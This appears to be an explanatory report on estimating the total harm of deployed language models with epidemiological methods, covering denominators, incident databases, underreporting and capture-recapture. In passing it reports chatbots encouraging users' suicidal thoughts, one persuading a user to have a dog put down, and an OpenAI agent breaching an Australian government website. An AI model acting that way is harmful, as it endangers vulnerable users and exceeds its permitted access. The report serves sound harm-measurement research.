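# Estimating the total harm caused by deployed language models with population health methods

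## Counts, rates and total harm

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on these models, as do many tools that summarise medical records, write code or answer customers. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have linked deployed models (those in actual use) to harms ranging from wrong answers that waste somebody's afternoon to the suicides of people who had confided in a chatbot, sometimes over thousands of messages. Epidemiology, the science of how often illness and injury occur in populations, in whom and why, has long dealt with harms that vary this widely in severity, and its methods offer a way to estimate the total harm the models have done.

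That total differs from what most research on AI safety measures. Risk assessments cover what a model could do, such as help someone build a weapon. Safety tests score a model's replies to prompts that testers wrote in advance. A model can fail such a test in a way that no real user encounters, or pass with a very low failure rate and still hurt many people because so many use it. The phrase "AI epidemiology" does not always refer to harm either. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) uses it for a scheme in which one language model grades the outputs of others for their fit with the evidence and with an institution's policies. Tempest-Walters leaves it to later studies to test whether low grades correlate with bad outcomes for people.

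### The basic measures

The unit to count is the harm event, which is one occasion on which a deployed model contributed to realised harm to a person, group or organisation. An incident is an event recorded in a database or report, and it may cover one harm event or thousands. Exposure means the opportunities for harm to occur, which analysts can count in users, conversations, decisions or hours. The harm rate is the number of harm events divided by exposure, in whichever unit they choose.

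Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period. Prevalence is the share of the population in a given state at one time or during a period. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users develop a harmful dependence on it each year, and each case lasts three months. The incidence is 1,000 a year, but only about 250 people are dependent on an average day, a prevalence of 0.025%. A survey that asks people how they are now measures prevalence, while a hospital's record of first admissions is closer to incidence. Confusing the two in this example would make the number of cases wrong by a factor of four.

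Burden is the total harm in a population, with each case weighted by its severity and duration. In epidemiology, surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on harms. Researchers doing passive surveillance wait for reports to come in, while those doing active surveillance search for cases, for example in chat logs or hospital records.

### From reports to harm events

Much of the evidence on harm from AI arrives as a count of reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such a count mixes together at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely a system is in use, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Written as a product, these give the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

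reported count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that a harm event ends up in a given data source. The identity is true almost by definition, since exposure times the harm rate is the number of harm events, and the reporting probability is the share of those events that reaches the source. It assumes that every report describes a real harm event and that no event appears twice. Where false or duplicate reports are common, an analyst has to remove them before using the identity.

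An invented example shows how far a count can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 users | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Harm events | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 5 | 15 | × 3 |

Reports triple, harm rises by half (from 100 events to 150) and the harm rate falls by half. A newspaper might print the first figure, a health ministry might plan for the second and a company might advertise the third. All three would be correct, but their readers would have quite different ideas of what had happened.

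The rise from 5 reports to 15 could also have other explanations. If the number of users and the reporting probability stayed the same, the harm rate must have tripled, and harm events rose from 100 to 300. If only reporting improved, from 5% to 15%, harm events stayed at 100. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes the general point with a year in which reported harms double: systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the count alone. Chance also matters when numbers are as small as 5. If harm events occur independently and the expected number of reports is 5, the actual number will fall below 2 or above 9 in about one year in fourteen.

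The reporting probability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because it depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise the part that AI played and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If half of the harm events reaching each filter passed it, 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, would pass all six. The real shares are unknown and surely differ by type of harm, since a death that leads to a lawsuit passes these filters far more easily than a slow loss of confidence or bad tax advice.

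Comparing two periods partly avoids this problem. If the reporting probability is low but constant, it cancels out, and dividing the trend in reports by the trend in exposure gives the trend in the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this, arguing that trends are more reliable than absolute figures when sources have a stable bias. That condition is hard to meet for a subject that has attracted as much press attention as chatbots have. In the invented example, the reporting probability doubled, so an analyst who assumed it was still 5% in the second year would estimate 300 harm events from 15 reports, twice the true number.

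The researchers' own case study shows the same pattern as the example, using real data. They estimated that US users' conversations with chatbots in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the exposure, rose from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Bad replies therefore increased by two thirds in total, while their share of the relevant conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. Both estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, and a bad reply does not necessarily lead to injury, so the numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. The opposite directions of the two trends are more credible than the numbers themselves, but after roughly allowing for error, the researchers put only a 59% probability on exposure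 having risen while harm per exposure fell. They also warn that total harm can be large and growing even when the rate is falling.

### Choosing the denominator

A rate needs a denominator. Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, regards the lack of agreed denominators as the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He gives self-driving cars as an example of a field that mostly avoids this problem. Crashes are visible and companies log the miles, so a regulator can compare crashes per million miles between firms and years. Hiring software is more typical. Nearly all of the largest US companies use applicant tracking systems, but the denominator needed is the number of individual hiring decisions the software shaped, which nobody has to disclose.

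In health care there are at least three candidates, and Santoro sets them out from the finest to the coarsest:

- The model output. This takes in every prediction, risk score or flag, whether or not a clinician ever sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds.
- The AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Better logging would make these countable, but most electronic health records do not mark them today.
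- The patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any capacity. Existing data come closest to supplying this one, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis.

The choice of denominator can change which of two hospitals looks safer. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patient encounters involving AI. The first has 10 harmed patients and 200,000 software outputs, while the second has 12 harmed patients and 400,000 outputs. The second hospital has a higher rate of harm per encounter (12 patients per 1,000, against 10) but a lower rate per output (3 per 100,000, against 5). A vendor could lower the per-output rate further, without benefiting any patient, by making its software run more often in the background.

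The choice of denominator doesn't change the estimated number of harm events if the rate and the exposure use the same unit, because the unit cancels. With chatbots, though, the rate and the exposure nearly always come from different sources, and their units may not match. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this mismatch by including the unit in their question template: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur per period? In the self-harm study, the opportunity was a conversation about suicide or self-harm, so multiplying the resulting rate by all chatbot conversations would give a total that is far too large.

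Santoro adds two cautions that apply well beyond hospitals. An average rate can hide large differences between groups, so he wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. Even a well-measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision does not show that the AI caused them, because some patients would have fared badly anyway. Showing causation requires a comparison with care provided without AI.

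The denominator chatbot companies publish most often is the number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a collective total of 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026. The 2026 figures cannot be added to get a total number of people, because many people use both companies' products and the monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks, most of whom a weekly count would miss.

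Each company's user numbers grew by roughly half in a year. If the harm rate per user had stayed the same, harm events would also have grown by roughly half, without any model becoming more dangerous. User numbers are also a crude measure of exposure because they don't measure how much each person uses the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, the longer they have had it. In its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Alphabet said that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users and that queries had tripled in a single quarter. Where harm rises with the number of conversations, the rate per user will go up as people use the product more, even if each conversation is as safe as before.

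### People who do not use a chatbot themselves

User counts also miss people who are harmed by language models without ever using one. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) address this gap with a distinction from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's own, deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from use by other people or institutions, such as when an insurer uses AI to help settle a claim, a hospital uses it to triage emergency patients, or a platform uses it to choose which health advice appears in someone's feed. Several of their examples involve scoring and ranking algorithms, which need not be language models, but the category clearly includes patients whose doctors consulted a chatbot and people who read false medical advice written by a model.

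In the first identity, if the harm events include people with only ambient exposure but the denominator is users, the rate counts victims who are outside the population it describes. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with voice-cloning fraud. They wanted to use the number of people targeted as the exposure, but fraudsters do not publish their failed attempts. The researchers could classify the trend only by using the general population at risk instead, which they call a rather weak denominator.

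Company data have the opposite problem, because they cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on cigarette buyers. In a survey they draw on, 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, which leaves a large group of non-users for comparison. But as of April 2026, they knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

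Proponents of the comparison with pollution acknowledge several limits. Unlike polluted air, AI can help as well as harm, depending on who uses it and for what. The relation between dose and effect may not even run in one direction, since moderate use might benefit a person whom heavy use would hurt. An analyst therefore cannot get a sensible total by multiplying a harm per hour of use by all the hours. The exposure also changes, because a company can update a model overnight for millions of people wherever they live, and the model adapts to each user. "Daily use of a chatbot" is thus a different thing for different people and in different months. The two kinds of exposure can also overlap, as when someone chooses to read health posts that an algorithm selected. Parikh and colleagues also worry that the comparison could make ordinary use look like an illness.

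None of this rules out using population health calculations, but a harm rate needs a date, a product and a population attached. Without a date, for example, a reader could apply a rate from 2024 to the models of late 2026, about which it is weak evidence. A total of harm events is also a gross figure that doesn't account for benefits. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing something worse. That would require a second estimate at least as hard to make as the first.

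### From harm events to burden

A plain sum of harm events would treat a death and a wasted afternoon as equals. The second identity corrects for this:

burden = the sum over harm types of (cases × attributable fraction × severity weight × duration)

The number of cases can be estimated from the first identity, by dividing reports by the reporting probability, or taken from a survey or health record that counts everyone with the outcome. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, and it is needed because a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. The severity weight (for health, a disability weight) runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Duration is in years, and for a death it is the years of life lost. The result is in healthy years lost, so losses of money or privacy must be converted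 to that unit before they can be included.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a million users have a spell of anxiety with an attributable fraction of 0.1, a weight of 0.05 and a duration of a tenth of a year, for a total of 500 years. Suppose also that there are 100 deaths with an attributable fraction of 0.2 and 40 years lost in each, for a total of 800 years. The deaths cause the greater harm, but if the attributable fraction for the anxiety were also 0.2, its total would be 1,000 years and would exceed that of the deaths. Because the four factors are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If each factor is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all four are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of sixteen.

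The formula uses the number of new cases. Prevalence, the number of people in a given state at a given time, already reflects how long cases last, so multiplying it by duration would count duration twice.

A limited search found no published estimate of the total harm from deployed language models across all types of harm. Mengesha and colleagues come nearest in method, but they take one harm at a time and ask whether it is growing. They state explicitly that their classification gives no information about a harm's absolute scale, and they decline to estimate any quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Besides self-harm, they examined three kinds of intentional harm. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only with the weak denominator. A sum of the available estimates is therefore at best a lower bound on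 the total harm, and the gap between the two is unknown.

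## Public incident databases and what they miss

Most of the public record of harm from AI is in incident databases, which editors or software fill mainly from news reports. This is passive surveillance, mostly at second hand, since somebody has to write about a harm before it can be added to a database. Three databases come up often in the research: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. All three cover every kind of AI, including language models, self-driving cars, facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people).

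### How the three databases collect entries

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. All reports about the same incident are filed under one number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a copy downloaded in March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

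The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation databases, which rely on long investigations by specialist teams, but it has no investigators. Its coverage depends on what journalists publish and on what a small group of people notice. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of those contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some use keyword alerts or search in other languages.

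The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels each remaining event as an incident (an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm), a hazard (an AI system plausibly could lead to harm) or unrelated. The software then labels the individual articles in the same way and gives the event the label that most of them received. Finally, it compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges them if a language model classifies them as belonging together.

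AIAAIC accepts public submissions and reviews them manually. It describes its repository as an independent, open, public interest initiative. The repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it is sudden, becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
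|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects entries | Editors, from submissions | Language models, from a news feed | Editors, from submissions |
| What one entry is | An alleged harm or near harm, with all reports about it | A cluster of articles on one event, labelled incident or hazard | A sudden event that became public |
| Latest size | Incident numbers up to 1783 (October 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |

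The first figure, from the AI Incident Database's home page, is the highest incident number editors had assigned, which is close to the number of entries. The second comes directly from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AIAAIC figure is a rough description from Richards and colleagues.

The OECD's total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but it includes hazards as well as harm, so the ratio doesn't show how much more harm the OECD has found. When Mengesha and colleagues looked earlier in 2026, 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries, or 37%, were hazards. The entries dated 10 November 2026 include a German official's forecast that AI could cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. Another entry with that date concerns an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June,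 which was back in the news because the prime minister had announced a new regulator.

The OECD labels its monitor a tracker of "media discourse". Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data to follow how press attention shifts between 14 themes, from child safety to cyberattacks. The data are well suited to that purpose. The trend in coverage also depends heavily on the denominator. According to the monitor's front page, AI incidents seem to be getting more press, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news.

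Growth in a manually edited database partly reflects how much work its editors do. They added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's roundup for that period, and 148 in the three months to July. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched the local press and worked backwards in time. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country, at a company or in a given quarter. The same batch includes incidents from 2021 and 2023 that editors had only just added, so counting entries by the date they appeared would put old harm in the wrong year.

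### Why an entry is not a case

The reported count in this report's first identity has to be a count of harm events. Database entries are a poor substitute because one entry can cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for the bad chatbot replies in their self-harm study, using a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many harms each one covered. The model found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

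Six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three reported safety tests, in which a tester had provoked the bad reply and nobody in distress was involved. The other three were composites, meaning articles about a general pattern. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association. The other two, an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms, accounted for nearly all the estimated harms. From 2024 to 2025, individual cases therefore rose threefold, entries sixfold and estimated harms at least five-thousandfold.

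The wide range is harder to handle because the entries have different kinds of uncertainty. Two entries determine the answer, and they contain estimates taken from elsewhere, so anyone who also used the original OpenAI figures would count those estimates twice.

The mismatch is common outside self-harm too. One entry from July 2026 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and the next entry covers a single compromised cloud account. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the choices that lead to this in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Some harms have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped to accuse families wrongly of fraud, and editors could defend making one entry for the whole affair or one for each family. Other harms repeat too often to enter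 separately, as when a popular language model gives thousands of people nearly the same false answer. The editors proposed recording these repeats as "variants" of a known incident. For harm spread across a whole society, with no identifiable individual victims, they make one broad entry, which they regard as the hardest type to compare with others.

Some of these problems inflate the count. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death linked to a chatbot can be in the news again for the lawsuit, the company's reply, a hearing and a settlement, months apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm question, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and composites by hand, they were left with three cases, in which four people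 were harmed. The same process reduced eight entries for 2024 to one case.

Disputed attribution is harder to correct, because an entry records an allegation. Incident 1783 concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide, and its source is a report on the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI. The editors' title includes "allegedly", as many of their titles do. According to Richards and colleagues, contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. This rule is sensible for a database meant to give early warning, but some entries will describe harms that would have happened without the AI system, or in which it played no real part.

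Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless think that a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is persuasive for common, mild harms, where the missing cases must far outnumber the duplicates. It is less persuasive for deaths, because a death that leads to a lawsuit has a good chance of being entered. If some of those deaths would have happened without a chatbot, the number of entries could exceed the number of deaths chatbots caused. The number of entries would then have to be multiplied by an attributable fraction to estimate the deaths caused.

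### Who appears in the record

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reading of the entries on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers coded every incident by hand, recording who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and the failures that contributed. They settled all disagreements by discussion.

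Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The largest category, loss of autonomy, appeared 178 times, mainly as impersonation (108) and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness (69). In all but one of these cases, the victims were people or organisations other than the user. Political manipulation appeared 95 times and sexualised images 46 times. Malicious use was the most common failure, in 198 incidents. The most common cause of harm to users was hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact.

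Li and colleagues conclude from this that people who choose to use generative AI take on little of the risk, while others bear most of the harm. But their sample, which they caution is probably unrepresentative in both scope and frequency, can't really support that conclusion for all harm. Journalists can find a fake video of a politician because it is made to be seen, but they have nothing to find when someone follows a chatbot's bad advice about a tax return or slowly stops seeing friends. In the whole dataset, the coders recorded addiction once, over-reliance once and emotional distress five times. Researchers would need large surveys or chat logs to learn whether those numbers are small because the harms are rare.

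The result also depends on which kinds of AI are included. Systems that produce text account for 219 of the 499 incidents, and most of the others involved images, video or audio, where deepfakes dominate. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found the opposite pattern, with the great majority of harm falling on the person interacting with the system. They take this as a sign that generative AI differs from older AI. That may well be true, but the earlier analysis used language models to classify the incidents, so the two analyses differ in method as well as in the kinds of AI they cover.

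When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case, which pushes the severity ratings upwards. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered greatly. This matters little for a map of possible harms, but someone estimating burden would need to separate the incidents in which harm was established from those in which the coders assumed it.

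### Six filters between a harm and an entry

The funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe explains much of this pattern. If half of harm events passed each of the six filters, 1.6% would remain at the end, but the differences in pass rates between harms matter more than the average. The table shows two harms at each filter, using invented pass rates.

| Filter | What has to happen | A death that leads to a lawsuit | Bad tax advice from a chatbot |
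|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm has occurred | 90% | 30% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the part AI played | 50% | 50% |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 95% | 20% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 60% | 1% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 50% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 100% | 90% |
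| All six | | 23% | 0.0135% |

With these figures, 100 such deaths would produce 23 entries, and about 7,400 pieces of harmful tax advice would produce one. The database would show 23 deaths for every case of bad advice, when there were actually 74 cases of bad advice for every death. No single adjustment factor can correct a total that mixes the two, so an analyst has to estimate the reporting probability separately for each type of harm, and preferably for each country and period.

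The filters also tend to be correlated. A single lawsuit by a family creates a record, names the AI system and attracts a journalist. A harm that never reaches a lawyer may fail at several filters for the same reason. Estimating the share of cases that pass each of the six filters and multiplying those shares can therefore mislead, unless each share is calculated only among cases that passed the previous filter.

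Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, especially when they occur in regulated industries or fashionable fields and the victims are individual, vocal, English-speaking and well resourced. Their standard example is a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and forces the company to make a public statement. They expect intermediate coverage of algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits, incidents found by academics, and incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons. They expect the least coverage of slow, diffuse and chronic harms to people with little power. For example, a credit-scoring model might penalise certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and the lender might replace it years later without anybody having identified the pattern.

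Li and colleagues add some omissions that bear directly on language models. Damage that accumulates, such as the loss of human creativity, has no triggering event and so hardly fits a definition that requires a single one. People who use a chatbot against the rules at work or in an examination have every reason to hide it, so those cases stay rare in the record however common they are. Companies have no incentive to publish the problems they find in their own development and testing. (Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this fills few gaps in the public databases.)

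### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

These arguments make it plausible that entries are a poor guide to the underlying harm, but they don't measure how poor. Measuring that requires a type of harm with both a voluntary record and a nearly complete one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving car collisions in California, where companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days and must also file the miles driven. The paper compares these filings with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its numbers are for cars and don't transfer directly to language models.

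The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. The researchers give its length as 85 months, although those dates span only 74. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the filings recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Delay was not the main reason for the weak correlation. When the researchers shifted the database series by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

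Part of this weakness would arise even in an unbiased sample. If the database had recorded a constant one in twelve collisions, the monthly counts would still jump between 0, 1 and 2 by chance, and so couldn't follow the true series closely. The low correlation therefore shows that the database is useless for monitoring collisions month to month, but it doesn't by itself show how biased the selection is.

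An episode from October 2023 gives better evidence of bias. Cruise, then one of the two largest operators of self-driving cars, suspended its service after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month in the compulsory filings, and that number fell to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, self-driving incidents rose over the following six months because coverage had surged. The rise was small enough to be chance, but a reader of the database would not have guessed that one of the main sources of collisions had disappeared.

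#### Phases and kappa

Abraham and colleagues did not expect the database to yield exact rates. They wanted to know whether it could at least show what stage a type of harm had reached, as health agencies did in the COVID-19 pandemic when they had to act on incomplete case counts. They defined six phases:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
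- Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate per unit of exposure.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the system, and no effective controls exist yet.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to reduce it have achieved little.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
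- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

Each phase has matching policies, from simple monitoring in the early phases to compulsory reporting and audits in the middle ones. A harm can also move back to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working.

The researchers then applied the same rules, based on the level and recent trend of the monthly counts, to the database and to the collision filings, and checked how often both gave the same phase. They did in 15.3% of the months. To judge such a figure one has to know how much agreement chance would produce, and Cohen's kappa makes that correction. Chance agreement is found by multiplying, for each phase, the share of months it has in one series by its share in the other, and adding up the results. Here it came to 9.7%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was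 possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated classifications would give on average, so 0.062 is close to nothing.

The result is slightly less damning than it looks, because agreement was impossible in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, so the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never came up in the collision filings. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times, which is still poor for a choice between a handful of phases. The rules are also fragile, since moving one threshold reclassified 26 of the 128 months in the database's full record on self-driving.

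A third comparison used an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages. It found three turning points in the database and five in the filings, and only two coincided. The turning points missing from the database probably correspond to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the events around Cruise.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 self-driving incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate per mile drifted down. Abraham and colleagues read this as a sign that the counts reflected growing use rather than growing danger. That may be right, but neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate is rough because some of the incidents happened outside California.

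#### What experts add

Abraham and colleagues conclude from these failures that software should not assign phases alone. They want a panel of experts in the technology to declare the phase based on the database, statistics and whatever else they know, much as public health officials declare the state of an epidemic.

To show how this might work, they read the self-driving reports. They excluded Tesla's cars, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and noticed that incidents outside California came from small trials. They assumed that a company has strong reasons not to make its cars more dangerous, so total risk would change mainly with miles driven. They then used the reports to pick three dates when the scale of driving changed: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They found that these dates captured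 two of the most policy-relevant breaks.

This is a reasonable way to read the database, but the example does not test it. The researchers who read the database had also analysed the collision filings, and no independent panel tried the same task without seeing those filings. The assumption about safety is also much weaker for language models, because a new version of a chatbot can be worse for some users than the one it replaces, and the company may not find out for weeks.

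Their second case, deepfakes, is closer to language models because nobody holds a complete record. The AI Incident Database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. The researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, halving the weight of each program's past popularity every two years. They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for press attention. After these corrections, risk was low until March 2022, then rose to a higher level and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

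Abraham and colleagues still found the break in 2022 when they varied the settings, but naming the period after it took judgement. They chose "endemic and unmitigated", although the six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", because they knew of no measure that had lowered the risk for good. The adjusted risk also depends on how exposure is measured. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-term average because the programs had become so popular. The stars programmers give to code are only a rough proxy for how many people use it to deceive someone, so it is hard to know whether the risk per use fell. The estimated effect of press attention was large but uncertain. A typical rise in searches went with 88% more incidents, but chance could explain the difference.

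The researchers have a practical reason to care about such labels. In February 2026 an editor's summary of recent entries, posted on the database's own blog, stated that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article on the post under a headline that ended with "study finds".

The test covered all collisions, most of which were probably too minor to interest a newspaper, so a database might track severe harms better than it tracked these. But a crash happens in a public street, usually with witnesses, and one company is plainly responsible for the car, none of which is true of a harmful conversation. If the trend in database entries is unreliable for crashes, an analyst would need positive evidence before trusting it for chatbots.

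### Estimating the share that is missing

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and most never do. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

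The range of reporting rates matters as much as the median. If 18% of cases are reported, the true number is about 5.6 times the reported one, and if 2% are, it is 50 times. Across the middle half of these studies, the multiplier therefore varies by a factor of nine. Drug safety also has trained reporters, standard forms and official bodies to receive them, so applying the median underreporting rate of 94% to chatbots would be a guess, probably too low for mild harms and possibly too high for deaths that end in court. The method is more transferable than the figure. Researchers can actively search a small, well-defined population for cases and count how many appear in the database.

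Where nobody can afford such a search, two incomplete lists can sometimes stand in for it. The technique is called capture-recapture, after the biologists who catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. Suppose that one list has 60 cases of a harm, another has 50, and 20 cases are on both. The first list then contains 20 of the 50 cases on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total must be 60 / 0.4 = 150. In general:

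estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

Together, the two lists contain 90 different cases (60 + 50 − 20), so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither. Counts this small make the estimate imprecise. A standard version of the formula, corrected for small samples, gives a total of 147, with a 95% interval from about 109 to 186.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Databases that draw on the same news are far from independent. For example, suppose the press has covered 250 cases, 50 of them prominent and 200 obscure. Database A has 40 of the prominent cases and 20 of the obscure ones, and database B has 35 and 15. The lists have 60 and 50 entries, as before, but now they share about 30, nearly all of them prominent. The formula gives a total of about 100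 instead of 250. If nine in ten harm events never reach the press, the real total is 2,500, and comparing two news-based lists cannot reveal the unreported ones.

Bad matching causes an error in the other direction. If the databases describe the same events so differently that the analyst recognises only 15 of the 20 shared cases, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. Duplicates also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. The OECD's monitor would need careful cleaning before anyone used it this way.

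Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for the same harm and cite an epidemiological paper on capture-recapture, but they do not apply the method to AI incidents. For 2025 they had only six individual cases from the AI Incident Database and three from the OECD's monitor, too few for a reliable estimate. The formula would give a total of 6 if the lists shared all three cases, 9 if they shared two and 18 if they shared one. They also think the two databases probably draw largely on the same sources. A more useful second list would come from people who learn of cases without reading about them in the news, such as coroners, crisis line staff or the companies that store the conversations.

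## Reports by companies and to authorities

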